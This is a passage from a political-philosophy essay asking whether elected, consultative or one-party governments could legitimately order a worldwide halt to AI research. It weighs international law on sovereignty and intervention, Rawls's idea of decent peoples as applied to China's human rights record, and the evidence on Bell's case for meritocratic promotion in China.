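These limits follow from sovereign equality, the UN Charter principle that every member state has the same legal standing whatever its size or power. If China's government could decide for Kenya because it controls China, Kenya's government could decide for China by the same reasoning. Every state would then have this right over all the others, and their rights would conflict whenever two states disagreed. Rawls took up the separate question of whether unelected governments also deserve equal moral respect. They already have equality in law, and China's own diplomats often appeal to it.

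The rule against intervention makes the limit more specific. According to the ICJ, a state may not coerce another on matters that each is free to decide for itself. In 2019, the United States and Britain refused to accept Nicolás Maduro as Venezuela's president and gave his rival, Juan Guaidó, control of Venezuelan assets. Hasar thinks that merely expressing support for Guaidó was lawful, but that these measures were probably unlawful because they took away a right that Venezuela was entitled to exercise through its rightful government.

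Each state can normally decide whether to permit AI research, at least where no treaty restricts that choice. A halt that disabled Kenyan laboratories would take the choice away from Kenya. Governments disagree about whether every remote cyber operation violates the target's sovereignty, and Britain has denied that any general rule makes it so. But Britain accepts that coercive cyber operations can break the rule against intervention, and the halt would be coercive on almost any definition. If it caused physical destruction or deaths, it might also count as a use of force.

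States also have a duty not to cause serious harm across borders. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged land in Washington State. The ICJ confirmed in its 2025 opinion on climate change that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the environment. It is less certain that the duty covers losses such as a closed laboratory, since the leading cases concern physical damage. The duty would be easier to apply if the halt shut down systems that hospitals or power grids depended on.

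This duty also gives the government that approves the halt grounds for complaint against other states. A country that lets a company build a system that could kill people everywhere may be failing in its own duty to the rest of the world. China and the United States could each fairly complain about a reckless laboratory in the other country. Such a complaint supports a demand that the other state control its laboratory, but it does not entitle the complaining state to decide what every laboratory on Earth may do.

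### Does the doctrine reward whoever seizes power?

The philosopher Thomas Pogge raised the best-known moral objection to these rules in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). He identified two privileges that the world gives to anyone who gains control of a country. The borrowing privilege lets rulers take loans in the country's name that their successors have to repay. The resource privilege lets rulers sell the country's oil or minerals and give the buyer valid ownership.

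Pogge compared seizing a country with an armed gang taking over a warehouse. The gang can sell the goods, but buyers don't become their owners, and the real owner can demand them back. If the same gang overthrows a government and sells the country's oil, international rules treat the buyers as the oil's owners. Pogge thought these rules give ambitious officers a reason to attempt coups, give dictators money for weapons and police, and leave later democracies with the dictators' debts. He therefore held wealthy countries partly responsible for these harms, since they uphold the rules and buy the oil.

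One of Pogge's remedies was for a young democracy to declare in its constitution that it would not repay money lent to any future government that took power unconstitutionally. Lenders would then have less reason to finance a coup, and an independent panel could decide which governments the declaration covered. Tinoco's case gives the idea some support. Taft made the bank bear the loss of the money it paid for the ruler's escape, although he would have protected an honest loan that the government used.

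One reply to Pogge is that somebody has to act for the country in the meantime. If every coup left a state without a legally recognized government, it could not renew an airline agreement, import medicine on credit or negotiate the release of prisoners, and ordinary people would suffer most. Another reply, which Roth develops, is that self-determination includes a people's right, in Roth's blunt phrase, "to be ruled by their own thugs". States treated control as a rough sign that a population accepted its rulers, and assumed that people would see foreign powers who came to replace those rulers as predators.

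People also obey out of fear, so control is weak evidence of consent, especially where the police are strong. The self-determination argument supports keeping foreigners out more than it supports the ruler's right to sell the oil. Still, both replies give outsiders good reason not to appoint another country's government, and Pogge's proposals leave most of the doctrine in place. Neither reply supports a government's claim to decide for people abroad. The engineer in Nairobi has never obeyed Beijing or Washington, so nobody can cite obedience as evidence that she accepts either government.

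### The halt under these rules

International law treats the elected, consultative and one-party governments' approval of the halt the same way, because all three control their countries and the doctrine of effective control ignores elections. Each may close laboratories on its own territory, subject to its treaties, and sign an agreement in its country's name. None of them, including the elected one, may close a laboratory in Nairobi just because it governs another country.

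International law does not accept control imposed from outside as a basis for government. This would apply to a system that could stop any AI project anywhere, even though the system would give its owner more power over the world's laboratories than many governments have over their own provinces. When Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990 and announced that it had annexed it, the Security Council declared the annexation void, and Kuwait's government kept its legal status in exile. The traditional test requires control that comes from a country's own politics, and rulers whom an outside power installs by force normally have to show that they don't take orders from it.

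The lawful way to halt work in Kenya would be to ask Kenya's government, whose consent would count as Kenya's even if the engineer objected. Pogge's worry applies to this consent too, because rulers who had seized power could sell it much as they sell their country's oil. A government that wanted signatures from almost 200 states would be able to buy some of them. Lawyers would have little ground for treating a junta's signature as less binding than an elected parliament's, although the people who lost their work might see a large difference.

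## Would a decent non-democratic government count as an equal, and is China one?

International law treats governments as equals whether or not they were elected. That keeps diplomacy going, but it does not show that an unelected government deserves the same respect as an elected one. Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that some unelected governments do. If China's government is one of them, other countries could not dismiss its approval of the halt merely because Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out.

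### Rawls's five types of society

Rawls wrote about peoples instead of states. A people, in his sense, has its own government and culture and is willing to treat other peoples as equals. He asked how far a liberal people should tolerate one that is not liberal. He used "toleration" to mean more than leaving such a people alone. Liberal peoples should also accept it as an equal member of what he called the Society of Peoples, and give it reasons for what they do.

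| Type of society | Basic human rights | Members' say in politics | How liberal and decent peoples should treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal people | Secures them, along with full civil liberties | Equal votes | As an equal |
| Decent people | Secures them | A substantial role, for example through their groups | As an equal |
| Benevolent absolutism | Honours most of them | No meaningful role | Respect its right to defend itself, without counting it as well-ordered |
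| Burdened society | Struggles to build the institutions they need | Varies | Help it to become liberal or decent |
| Outlaw state | Violates them, or wages war for its own advantage | Varies | Refuse to tolerate it, and intervene in grave cases |

To find rules for this society, Rawls imagined representatives of liberal peoples choosing principles without knowing how large, rich or powerful their own countries were. He thought they would choose eight: peoples are independent, keep their treaties, are equal, do not intervene in each other's affairs, fight only in self-defence, honour human rights, observe limits in war, and help burdened societies. He believed representatives of decent peoples, choosing in the same way, would accept the same eight, and this agreement is a large part of his case for treating decent peoples as equals. He also thought that contempt from liberal countries would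 breed resentment, and that a decent society is more likely to reform if others respect it.

Rawls argued that a government can reasonably demand equality abroad even if it denies equality to its own members. In his view, how a society treats its own members and how it treats other societies are different matters. His example was that a government can sensibly consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on a question of policy, although only the Catholic Church is a hierarchy.

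### Kazanistan

Rawls imagined a Muslim country, Kazanistan, as an example of a decent non-democratic society. Only Muslims can hold its highest offices, but people of other faiths worship without fear and can rise to senior ranks in the army. Its rulers do not seek an empire. People take part in politics as members of groups, and the country has never adopted one person, one vote.

Six guidelines govern how Kazanistan's rulers consult the country's groups. The rulers must consult every group, and everyone must belong to one. Each group's representatives must include some of its own members, who know and share its basic interests. The rulers must weigh what each group tells them, and officials must explain the decision if anyone asks. Decisions should follow the country's special priorities, which include respect for its religious minorities. Those priorities must fit into a system of cooperation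 whose fair terms everyone can know. In Rawls's story, dissent has already led to important reforms in the rights of women.

Rawls did not claim that any such country existed, though he cited the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Jews and Christians as a partial precedent. Tan (2005) suggested in *International Toleration* that the constitutions of Tunisia, Jordan, Singapore, Malaysia, Kuwait and possibly Saudi Arabia came close. Tan did not list China. The consultative government in the halt case is the same kind as Kazanistan's.

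### China's conduct toward its neighbours

A decent society has no aggressive aims. It pursues its interests through trade and diplomacy, and if it seeks more influence, it does so in ways that leave other societies independent.

China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and it has settled its land borders with 12 of its 14 neighbours. Its leaders often cite the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China agreed with India in 1954. These include equality, non-aggression and non-interference. They overlap with about half of Rawls's eight principles, and the most obvious omission is human rights.

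China's conduct at sea is harder to reconcile with the test. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China, which had refused to take part, called the ruling void. Its coastguard has since used water cannon against Philippine boats, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb in a clash in June 2024. The Chinese government says its ships are defending Chinese territory against intruders.

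Taiwan is the most serious case. A 2005 Chinese law provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or peaceful unification becomes impossible, and the armed forces have repeatedly held large exercises around the island since 2022. Beijing answers that Taiwan is part of China, so using force there would be an internal matter rather than aggression. Most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state, but Rawls's test concerns other societies, and Taiwan has had its own elected government for decades. A plan to conquer 23 million people who do not want Beijing's rule would be hard to describe as respect for another society's political order.

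China therefore partly fails this test. A country can press a territorial claim and still be decent, and many liberal countries have such disputes. China's threat to use force against Taiwan is different because carrying it out would end that society's independence.

### Human rights in Xinjiang and elsewhere

A decent society must also secure basic human rights for everyone in it. Rawls kept the list short so that people outside the liberal tradition could accept it. It covers life (including the means of subsistence), freedom from slavery and forced occupation, personal property, some liberty of conscience, and the similar treatment of similar cases. He also included Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, subject to questions of interpretation. Those articles include bans on torture and arbitrary detention. The range stops just before Article 19, which protects free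 expression.

China's record on subsistence is excellent. According to the World Bank, the number of Chinese people in extreme poverty fell by close to 800 million over four decades. The government calls subsistence and development the primary human rights, and Rawls agreed that a right to life means little without food and security. But he did not allow a government to trade the other basic rights for them.

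The most serious evidence against China comes from Xinjiang, a western region where Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples live. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China had committed serious violations there. It found a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention, at least from 2017 to 2019, which it said might amount to crimes against humanity. It also judged reports of torture and sexual violence in the camps to be credible. The office drew on 40 interviews, satellite images and Chinese official documents. Two years later it said that many of the laws and policies behind the abuses remained in place.

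In a long reply, the Chinese government said that the camps were vocational schools that taught Mandarin, law and job skills to people influenced by extremists, and that all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019. It pointed to real attacks, including one in 2014 in which attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming. It said the UN assessment was based on disinformation from anti-China forces. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the findings. Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar were among the countries that voted with China.

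The council rejected a debate without examining the evidence, so its vote reveals more about alliances than about the camps. The terrorist attacks explain why China wanted a policy against extremism, but they don't justify detaining large numbers of people who had committed no crime. China passes this test only if the UN office is wrong about the main facts. Beijing disputes those facts rather than defending arbitrary detention. Tan sees such denials as evidence that governments accept human rights as a common standard, even while they violate them.

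Religious freedom is a more mixed case, because Rawls did not require equality between religions. The Communist Party bars its members from religious belief, which in practice keeps believers out of the top posts. Kazanistan likewise keeps non-Muslims out of its top posts, and Rawls still called it decent. But he also required that no religion be persecuted and that people be able to practise theirs "in peace and without fear".

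The Chinese constitution protects "normal religious activities", and a 2018 government paper reported nearly 200 million believers and about 144,000 registered places of worship. People who worship outside the registered system risk detention or prison. The government banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, in 1999 and has jailed many of its followers. In October 2025 police detained nearly 30 pastors and staff of Zion Church, an unregistered Protestant church. Officials say they enforce the law against illegal organizations, but this defense doesn't help much, because under Rawls's test the law itself is in question.

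Rawls also required a decent society to let people emigrate and to help them do so, because its religious freedom may be unequal. Hundreds of thousands of people leave China in a typical year. *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren 2017) notes that the Party lets prominent dissidents go abroad, which reduces their influence at home. Yet police in Xinjiang ordered residents to hand in their passports in 2016, and authorities elsewhere impose exit bans on some activists and on relatives of people under investigation. The government says that the bans have a legal basis and apply to individuals. China still has difficulty meeting Rawls's requirement, because the minorities with the best reasons to leave have often found it hardest to do so.

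### Law and the common good

Rawls's next test is whether the law imposes real moral duties. Slaves obey only because their owners would punish them, but people in a decent society see most of the law as part of a system of cooperation that takes their interests into account, even if they had no vote on it.

Much of Chinese law meets this standard. People in Shanghai who pay their debts or stop at red lights are not merely yielding to force, and citizens can sue government bodies over many everyday decisions. It is harder to say the same of Xinjiang's 2017 anti-extremism rules, which treat an "abnormal" beard as a sign of extremism. A Uyghur man who shaves because he fears detention is obeying a command rather than fulfilling a duty. Rawls required a legal system to create real duties for everyone in the territory, so a system that does this for most people but not for a minority falls short.

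The officials who run the system must also sincerely, and not unreasonably, believe that it serves a common good. Chinese scholars have argued that China's system does. Sinification's *Why Chinese Democracy is Better than Western Democracy* presents the views of Yan Yilong, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yan argues that it recognizes the people as a whole and can therefore serve their "overall, long-term and fundamental interests", whereas American politics serves the richest 1%.

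Many officials probably do believe something like this. But Rawls thought that no official could reasonably believe it while the state systematically violated the rights of some of its members. He also expected officials to defend the law publicly, in court. In 2022 a court in Shandong tried the lawyers Xu Zhiyong and Ding Jiaxi behind closed doors for subversion, after they had met other activists to discuss politics. It later sentenced them to 14 and 12 years in prison. Because the trials were closed, officials did not explain in open court how the law served the common good in these cases.

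### Who gets a hearing in China

The last test is consultation. Each group in a decent hierarchical people has a body that speaks for it. Members can object, and officials must give a conscientious reply. The objectors may reject the reply, explain why, and expect a fuller one. If officials refuse to listen because they think the objectors are incompetent, Rawls calls the regime paternalistic.

China has an institution that closely resembles this on paper. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) has about 2,170 national members in 34 sectors, including trade unions, women's organizations, religious circles and ethnic minorities. Backer (2018) describes consultative democracy under Xi as a system built around the CPPCC, where the Party works with eight small allied parties, rather than around popular elections. *Democratic Centralism*, an article in the Party journal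 *Qiushi*, makes the official case that consultation between the CPPCC and the people's congresses ensures that decisions reflect the will of all participants.

The Party, however, has the decisive say over the CPPCC's membership, and a member of the Party's Politburo Standing Committee chairs it. The CPPCC can advise but cannot block a law. That alone would not disqualify it, because Rawls did not require a power to block. The bigger problem is that a group's representatives must share its interests and be able to voice them, but a Uyghur member who condemned the detentions would be in danger.

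Consultation is more substantial in towns and counties. Baogang He and Mark Warren define deliberation as influence through persuasion rather than threats or payments, and they found a good deal of it under authoritarian rule. In 2005, Wenling, a city in Zhejiang province, began letting residents chosen almost at random discuss the local budget. In Haining, in the same province, people with a grievance could choose jurors from a pool of 100 that included 40 ordinary citizens, and the jurors could vote on whether the government had done its job. A legal database that He and Warren searched contained 193 official documents on public hearings from 2001, 1,833 from 2010 and 1,476 from 2016.

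He and Warren call this system authoritarian deliberation. Party officials choose the topics, keep most discussions local and prevent them from spreading to national politics. They consult largely because it absorbs discontent, shows them what people want, and lets them share the blame for painful decisions. Rawls noticed a similar pattern in Islamic history, where a caliph often consulted his subjects to secure their loyalty or measure the opposition. Consultation with mixed motives can still benefit people, such as a villager who wins fair compensation for land. But a government that consults for these reasons will probably stop when a topic threatens it.

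Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur economist in Beijing, ran a website where Uyghurs and Han Chinese could discuss their differences, and he asked the government to honour its own laws on regional autonomy. He did not call for independence. This was almost exactly the kind of dissent that Rawls wanted a decent society to answer, since it appealed to the state's own idea of justice. In 2014 a court sentenced him to life in prison for separatism. The government maintains that he used the website to incite ethnic hatred.

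Protest can still change policy in China. In November 2022 people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest Covid lockdowns, and within weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions. The protests may well have had an effect, but officials attributed the change to a milder form of the virus and gave the protesters no reasoned reply. Police detained some of them.

### A reformed system that might pass

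In *Decent Democratic Centralism*, Angle (2005) examined whether China could become decent without becoming a liberal democracy. Under democratic centralism, the official organizing principle of Chinese politics, members and lower bodies contribute their views before a decision, and everyone carries it out afterwards. Angle argued that a reformed version might be legitimate by the standards of both contemporary Chinese political theory and Rawls's idea of decency. Its legitimacy would depend partly on how much diversity of belief it allowed.

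The argument is plausible because Rawls asked for much less than democracy. China could keep one-party rule and still let the CPPCC's groups choose their own representatives, protect them when they criticized the leadership, and require ministers to answer them in public. It would also have to end arbitrary detention and let unregistered churches worship. These changes would take away some of the tools the Party uses to stay in power, which may be why its leaders have not made them.

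He and Warren saw two possible futures. Local deliberation could make authoritarian rule more stable, or people could come to expect a say and gradually push the system toward democracy. They thought the first more likely in the short term and knew of no country that had become democratic in the second way. They also reported that Xi had reversed much of the liberalization of earlier decades while consultation continued to spread. So China could conceivably pass Rawls's tests one day, but its leadership has not been moving steadily in that direction.

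### Benevolent absolutism or outlaw state?

If weak consultation were China's only failure, it would be a benevolent absolutism. Its government has raised living standards enormously, and most Chinese people live without fear of attack or hunger, but they have no meaningful role in national decisions.

The findings on Xinjiang make this label hard to defend. Rawls wrote in one passage that benevolent absolutisms honour human rights and in another that they honour most of them, which leaves some room for lapses. But he called states that violate the rights of minorities at home as a matter of policy outlaw states, even if they threaten nobody abroad. If the UN office is right, China belonged in that category at least from 2017 to 2019, whatever one thinks about Taiwan. It would leave the category by ending the policies, but the office's later statement suggests that it had not done so by 2024.

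Others have reached different conclusions. *Japan's China engagement conundrum* (2020), an opinion article in the Japan Times, argued that Russia and China had come to resemble what Rawls called an outlaw state. In *Justice and the Rise of China*, Wong (2017) thought that China's rise at least raised the question of whether it was a decent people in Rawls's sense. But Wong rejected Rawls's approach because it avoids any account of human nature and so misses harms such as China's household registration system, which Wong thinks keeps many migrant workers in unfree labour.

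Rawls allowed forceful intervention against outlaw states only in grave cases, so the label "outlaw" is not in itself a licence to attack. He treated the choice between criticism, sanctions and other measures as a matter of political judgement. The label also does not apply to the Chinese people, because Rawls distinguished an outlaw state's leaders from its civilians, whom the leaders often keep in ignorance.

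### The same tests for the United States

Rawls also criticised his own country severely, writing that the United States had overturned democracies in Iran, Guatemala and Chile, and that some would add Nicaragua. In his account, monopolistic and oligarchic interests prompted these operations, and the government carried them out "without the knowledge or criticism of the public". He also called the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki a very grave wrong. He argued that a liberal society that fights for wealth or power no longer honours the Law of Peoples and becomes an outlaw state.

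Holding elections therefore doesn't guarantee that a state passes Rawls's tests. Rawls listed basic health care for all and public financing of elections among the things a stable liberal society needs, and the United States provides neither in full. It still does far better than China on the tests of dissent and religious freedom. Americans can publish books about the coup in Chile, and Harvard University Press published Rawls's own criticism.

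His complaint about covert operations closely fits the American version of the halt. A president who signed a secret finding to disable laboratories abroad would be intervening in other societies without the public's knowledge, as earlier presidents did. The excuse would again be national security, although this time the danger might be real.

### Should decent peoples be equals at all?

Tan argues that Rawls was too generous to decent peoples. Liberal countries tolerate illiberal religions and philosophies at home, but they do not let anyone replace the liberal constitution. Tan sees no reason why the same principle of toleration should require them to respect illiberal political systems abroad.

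Tan also thinks that Rawls's safeguards would not protect the people who live under such systems. A woman who objects to her subordinate position might have to complain through a male head of household or a religious leader, whose authority she is challenging. She may emigrate, but that means giving up her family, language and culture, and no other country has a duty to admit her. She would not qualify as a refugee if the world had accepted her society as decent.

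The American philosopher Allen Buchanan also wanted a stricter standard. In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004) he argued that states should recognize a new government as legitimate only if it protects basic human rights, and that it should be at least minimally democratic where the country has the institutions for it. In an earlier article he objected that Rawls treated peoples as largely self-sufficient, even though global rules on trade, finance and property shape lives everywhere. Principles for separate societies therefore leave out much of what justice has to cover. AI supports his point, since one country's decision about it could change everyone's prospects.

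Neither objection is an argument for invasion. Tan distinguishes judging a government from using force against it, and thinks liberal countries should withhold full membership, criticize openly and offer incentives such as trade. Rawls thought governments should not even offer each other subsidies to become more liberal.

In *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, Maffettone defends Rawls against the criticism that a decent government must oppress people to keep a diverse society under a single doctrine. Maffettone replies that calling a use of power oppressive presupposes a standard for its proper use, and that the critics take theirs from liberalism, so they assume from the start that every society should be liberal.

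The other criticism is that liberal peoples choosing rules among themselves would surely include all their liberal rights, which would exclude decent peoples. Maffettone answers that liberal peoples already protect those rights at home and would lose some control over them by making them international. For example, a democracy facing repeated terrorism might want to restrict speech that supports terrorists, and it would have to justify this to other countries instead of deciding for itself. Maffettone draws on Buchanan, who recognizes in his later work that international rights reduce self-determination. It remains an open question how much weight that loss deserves.

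Maffettone defers to another philosopher, Thomas Porter, on Tan's point about toleration at home. In Porter's view, liberals owe a justification to anyone willing to follow fair terms for the right reasons, even if that person or society is not liberal. *Beyond Democracy Promotion* adds the practical argument that Western governments might get more security and steadier development, and possibly more democracy in the long run, if they accepted decency as a starting point.

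These replies explain why liberal countries might choose a short list of common rules, but they answer the woman in Tan's example less well. Self-determination belongs to her society as a whole, and her complaint is that other members exercise it for her. The dispute would matter a great deal for a reformed China of the kind Angle described, but it hardly matters for China as it is, because mass arbitrary detention violates Rawls's standard as well as Tan's and Buchanan's.

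### What equality would allow

If China reformed and passed every test, other peoples would have to take its proposals seriously, give it reasons for their own policies and stop pressing it to become liberal. China could speak for its own people with full moral authority and help to write common rules on AI. This would be a real gain over the one-party government in the halt case.

Counting as an equal would not give China a right to order the halt, because the principles that would protect it from interference would also protect Kenya. Rawls wrote that no people has a right to self-determination at the expense of subjugating another, and he held liberal and decent peoples to the same rules. Either the elected government or Kazanistan would wrong Kenya by closing its laboratories without its agreement, at least while Kenya was following the rules itself.

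A government might answer that the halt would do more good than harm across the world. Rawls thought peoples would reject this way of deciding, because no people would agree to a basic principle that let gains to others outweigh its own hardships. Rawls's argument is weaker where the halt would save Kenyans too, but then Kenya would have good reason to agree to it if someone showed it the evidence.

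Rawls allowed peoples to act against outlaw states, and a government that knowingly let a company risk everyone's lives might deserve similar treatment. But the halt would also stop careful laboratories in countries that had done nothing wrong.

Rawls looked to common institutions for decisions that concern everyone. He imagined a future world of regional federations and bodies such as the United Nations, "capable of speaking for all the societies of the world". He made this remark in passing and did not explain how such a body would vote or what it could order. He thought it might condemn grave violations of human rights and, in the worst cases, authorize sanctions or force. He rejected a world government, which he expected to become either a despotism or a fragile empire full of civil wars.

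A body of this kind would have a much better claim to order the halt than any single government, because its members would have joined as equals and accepted its procedures. Today's UN falls well short, since five countries, including China and the United States, can each veto a decision of the Security Council. Even in Rawls's ideal version, the engineer in Nairobi would be heard only through Kenya's government. Tan would start from individuals like her and ask what rules they would accept if they didn't know which country they would live in.

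## Do able leaders and public approval make up for the lack of elections?

China's government fails several of Rawls's tests, but many of its defenders would start instead by arguing that China picks its leaders well and that most Chinese people are content with the result. If they are right, the one-party government in the halt case might have a domestic mandate even though voters never elected it.

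The best-known version of this argument in English is *The China Model* (2015) by Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian political theorist who taught for years at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bell defends political meritocracy, the view that a country should choose its top leaders for their ability and virtue rather than by popular vote. He noticed that China's system had meritocratic features when the Communist Party began recruiting more of his best students.

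### Bell's complaints about voting

Bell finds four faults in electoral democracy, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Most voters know little about politics and have little reason to learn, because a single vote almost never decides an election. The very rich have too much influence. Voters decide matters that affect foreigners and future generations, who have no vote. Competitive campaigns encourage smears and partisanship, which damage social harmony, a value Bell takes from the Confucian tradition.

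Some defenders of democracy reply that a crowd can judge well even if most of its members can't. Bell answers that this works only when the members already know something about the question. Others say that equal votes are a fair procedure whatever the results. Bell asks why a country shouldn't then toss a coin, which is also fair. Most people would object, so they must care about results too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only fairness matters in an election. But voting, unlike a coin toss, takes account of what people want and lets them punish a government for a bad term, so good results are not the only reason to prefer it.

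Bell (2017), in *Assessing China's Political System*, argues that these faults do the most harm at the top of large countries, because a bad leader in China or the United States can do damage everywhere. A small country can survive a foolish government, and the rest of the world may hardly be affected. Bell mentions AI as one of the challenges that call for experienced leaders who think about the long term.

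### Ability, virtue and three levels of government

Bell would keep elections in villages, where voters know the candidates and mistakes do limited damage. Regional governments would test different policies, and the central government would spread the ones that worked. At the top, the Party would choose leaders based on examinations, long experience in lower posts and assessments by colleagues. Bell admits that examinations measure social skill poorly, and suggests using age and gender as rough guides to it. He relies mainly on colleagues to judge a candidate's virtue.

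Bell thinks this system needs one-party rule, because people will spend decades training for high office only if they expect the training to count. Competitive elections at the top would let a complete beginner overtake them, and he gives Donald Trump as an example.

Bell's example of careful selection is how the Party's Organization Department, which manages senior appointments, chose its own secretary general. It used nominations, written and oral examinations, and inspections of each candidate's record, and the winner then needed the support of at least eight of twelve ministers. Bell still could not find out why some officials rise while others who seem equally qualified do not. When he asked an official in Shanxi province about this in 2017, the official replied that universities also keep their discussions of job candidates private. Bell accepted the comparison, but it is weak because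 a rejected professor can apply elsewhere and a university's choice does not put anyone in charge of a country.

Many readers took the book as praise for the government in power. Bell insists that it defends an ideal for judging that government, which still falls far short of it. He wants freer speech, the rule of law and more room for independent organizations. He also recommends the ideal only where it fits a country's size, history and public opinion, so he would not urge it on Italy or Canada.

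Andrew Nathan, a political scientist at Columbia University, objects in ChinaFile's *The Problem With the China Model* that Bell compares democracy as it is with China as it might become. Bell lists corruption, religious repression and the harsh treatment of dissent among China's faults, but he treats them as problems that reform could fix, while treating the faults of elections as permanent. Bell insists on the gap between the ideal and China's current practice, which makes his book more honest but less useful to the government in the halt case. If the ideal is what would justify one-party rule, the present leaders can claim a mandate only to the extent that they already live up to it.

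### Bai's mixed government

Tongdong Bai, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, shares many of Bell's doubts about voters but would keep elections at the national level. Bai wrote the Notre Dame review, in which he sets out a hybrid regime that draws mostly on Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. The regime puts the rule of law and basic liberties first. Under it, local government is fully democratic, regions largely run themselves, and the national government combines elections with selection on merit. In *Against Political Equality* (2019), Bai describes a legislature in which voters elect one house, and members of the other qualify through examinations or good service in lower posts.

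Bell once favoured a similar scheme. He gave it up because he expects an elected house to push the unelected one aside as people come to feel that power belongs to those they voted for. Britain's House of Lords, which is unelected, lost its veto over most laws in 1911, which gives his prediction some support. Bai replies that Bell's system also depends on public support, and that if education can teach people to value rule by one meritocratic party, it can teach them to value a mixed legislature. He also doubts that training leaders requires one-party rule, since ambitious people only need worthwhile work while their party is out of power. American politicians can already find such work outside government.

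Bai's government would have a much better claim to a domestic mandate than Bell's, because voters could block laws they disliked and replace the people who proposed them. But China has no nationally elected house, so its leaders can't rely on this argument.

### Do the ablest officials rise?

Bell's case also depends on whether China promotes officials on merit. Researchers usually test this by asking whether officials whose regions' economies grow faster are more likely to be promoted. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, found that they were, and their paper became a standard source for the idea that Chinese officials compete for promotion by raising growth. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, found no such link among members of the Central Committee, the Party's body of senior officials.

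Later findings were more complicated. *Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2014) found that growth and connections worked together. *Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) compared officials of different ranks. *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao, 2024) covered more than four decades and found that connections mattered but growth did not.

| Study | Officials | Main result |
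|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhou | Provincial leaders, 1979–1995 | Faster growth made promotion more likely and removal less likely |
| Shih and colleagues | Central Committee members at the Party congresses of the reform era | No reward for growth; factional ties, education and tax collection helped |
| Jia and colleagues | Provincial leaders, 1993–2009 | One standard deviation more growth raised the chances of connected leaders by 5.3 points more than those of others; the average promotion rate was 7% |
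| Landry and colleagues | Provincial, prefectural and county leaders appointed 1999–2007 | Growth counted for more at lower ranks |
| Su and Tao | Provincial leaders, 1978–2020 | No effect of growth; having worked with the top leader added about 7 to 17 points to a promotion rate of roughly 10% |

Mistakes in the data explain part of the disagreement. According to Su and Tao, a 2010 study corrected errors in Li and Zhou's data and could not reproduce their finding. Michael Wiebe found no link between growth and promotion in prefectures, the level between provinces and counties, and then rechecked the main papers that had reported one. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), he attributes their findings to data errors and to statistical models whose results disappear after reasonable changes. Zeng and Wong, in *Time Is Power*, criticize the usual method because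 they think a single promotion is a poor measure of career success. Their own results favour the view that officials are promoted on merit.

It is also hard to tell whether officials are promoted for their ability or their friendships, because an able official may both run a province well and impress powerful people. Su and Tao therefore followed the same officials as the top leader changed. When a governor's former colleague takes over the Party, the governor gains a powerful friend without becoming any more able. This raised the governor's chance of promotion in a given year by about 17 percentage points, while growth made no measurable difference. The margin of error in their simpler model is consistent with a gain of up to about 1.5 points from one standard deviation more growth.

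This is strong evidence that connections matter, but it does not prove that merit is irrelevant. A leader who can promote only one official in ten may choose former colleagues because he knows which of them are good. Jia and colleagues found that connections helped strong performers and did little for weak ones. They suggest that a top leader can safely promote an able subordinate only if that person is also loyal. Some ties even seem to hurt. *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite* (Fisman and colleagues, 2020) found that sharing a home city or college with a sitting Politburo member lowered a candidate's chance of joining the Politburo by 5 to 9 percentage points.

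Bell also replies that growth is too narrow a measure of merit. Senior leaders also need to persuade people and build alliances, so loyalty and patronage near the top may be a sign that meritocracy is working. That may be true of some appointments, but if promoting strong performers and promoting friends both show merit, it is hard to think of a pattern of promotions that would count against the theory.

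A government that wants to reward merit still has to measure it. *The Limits of Meritocracy*, a paper on Chinese mayors, found that mayors who reported better results in enforcing the One Child Policy were more likely to be promoted. A measure the mayors could not manipulate did not predict promotion. The paper concludes that the government probably did want able mayors but underestimated how easily they could misreport their results.

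Growth seems to matter most for promotion in the lower ranks. Landry and colleagues explain this by the rulers' interest in staying in power, since a talented provincial leader might threaten them but a talented county official would not. Wiebe also found a correlation between growth and promotion at county level, although he accepts that it does not show that growth caused the promotions. This pattern fits poorly with Bell's view that merit matters most at the top. The leaders who would approve the halt hold the posts where the evidence for selection on merit is weakest.

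### The end of presidential term limits

In March 2018 the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2, with three abstentions, to remove the president's limit of two consecutive terms. The limit had been in the constitution since 1982 and was part of the effort to prevent another Mao. It never applied to the leadership of the Party or the army, where most of the power lies, but it had encouraged leaders to give up all three posts at about the same time. Xi Jinping took a third term as Party leader in October 2022 and as president the following March.

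A meritocrat can defend removing term limits, since it seems wasteful to force out a successful leader on a fixed date. Angela Merkel governed Germany for 16 years, but she had to win four elections to do so. An examination or a good record can show that someone was fit to govern at 55, but somebody still has to decide whether the same person is fit at 75. In China, senior officials make that decision, and many of them owe their positions to the leader they would be judging. Su and Tao estimate that in the Xi era, having worked with Xi raised a provincial leader's chance of promotion by about 11 percentage points.

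Recent appointments also give reason to doubt the selection process. Qin Gang became foreign minister in December 2022 and Li Shangfu became defence minister the following March. Each lost the job after about seven months, and the Party later expelled Li for bribery. The removals show that the leadership can correct some of its mistakes, but nobody has a comparable way to correct the top leader's. One of Nathan's criticisms of Bell is that rulers abuse power because independent institutions do not check them, and better recruitment does not supply those checks.

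### "What makes you boss?"

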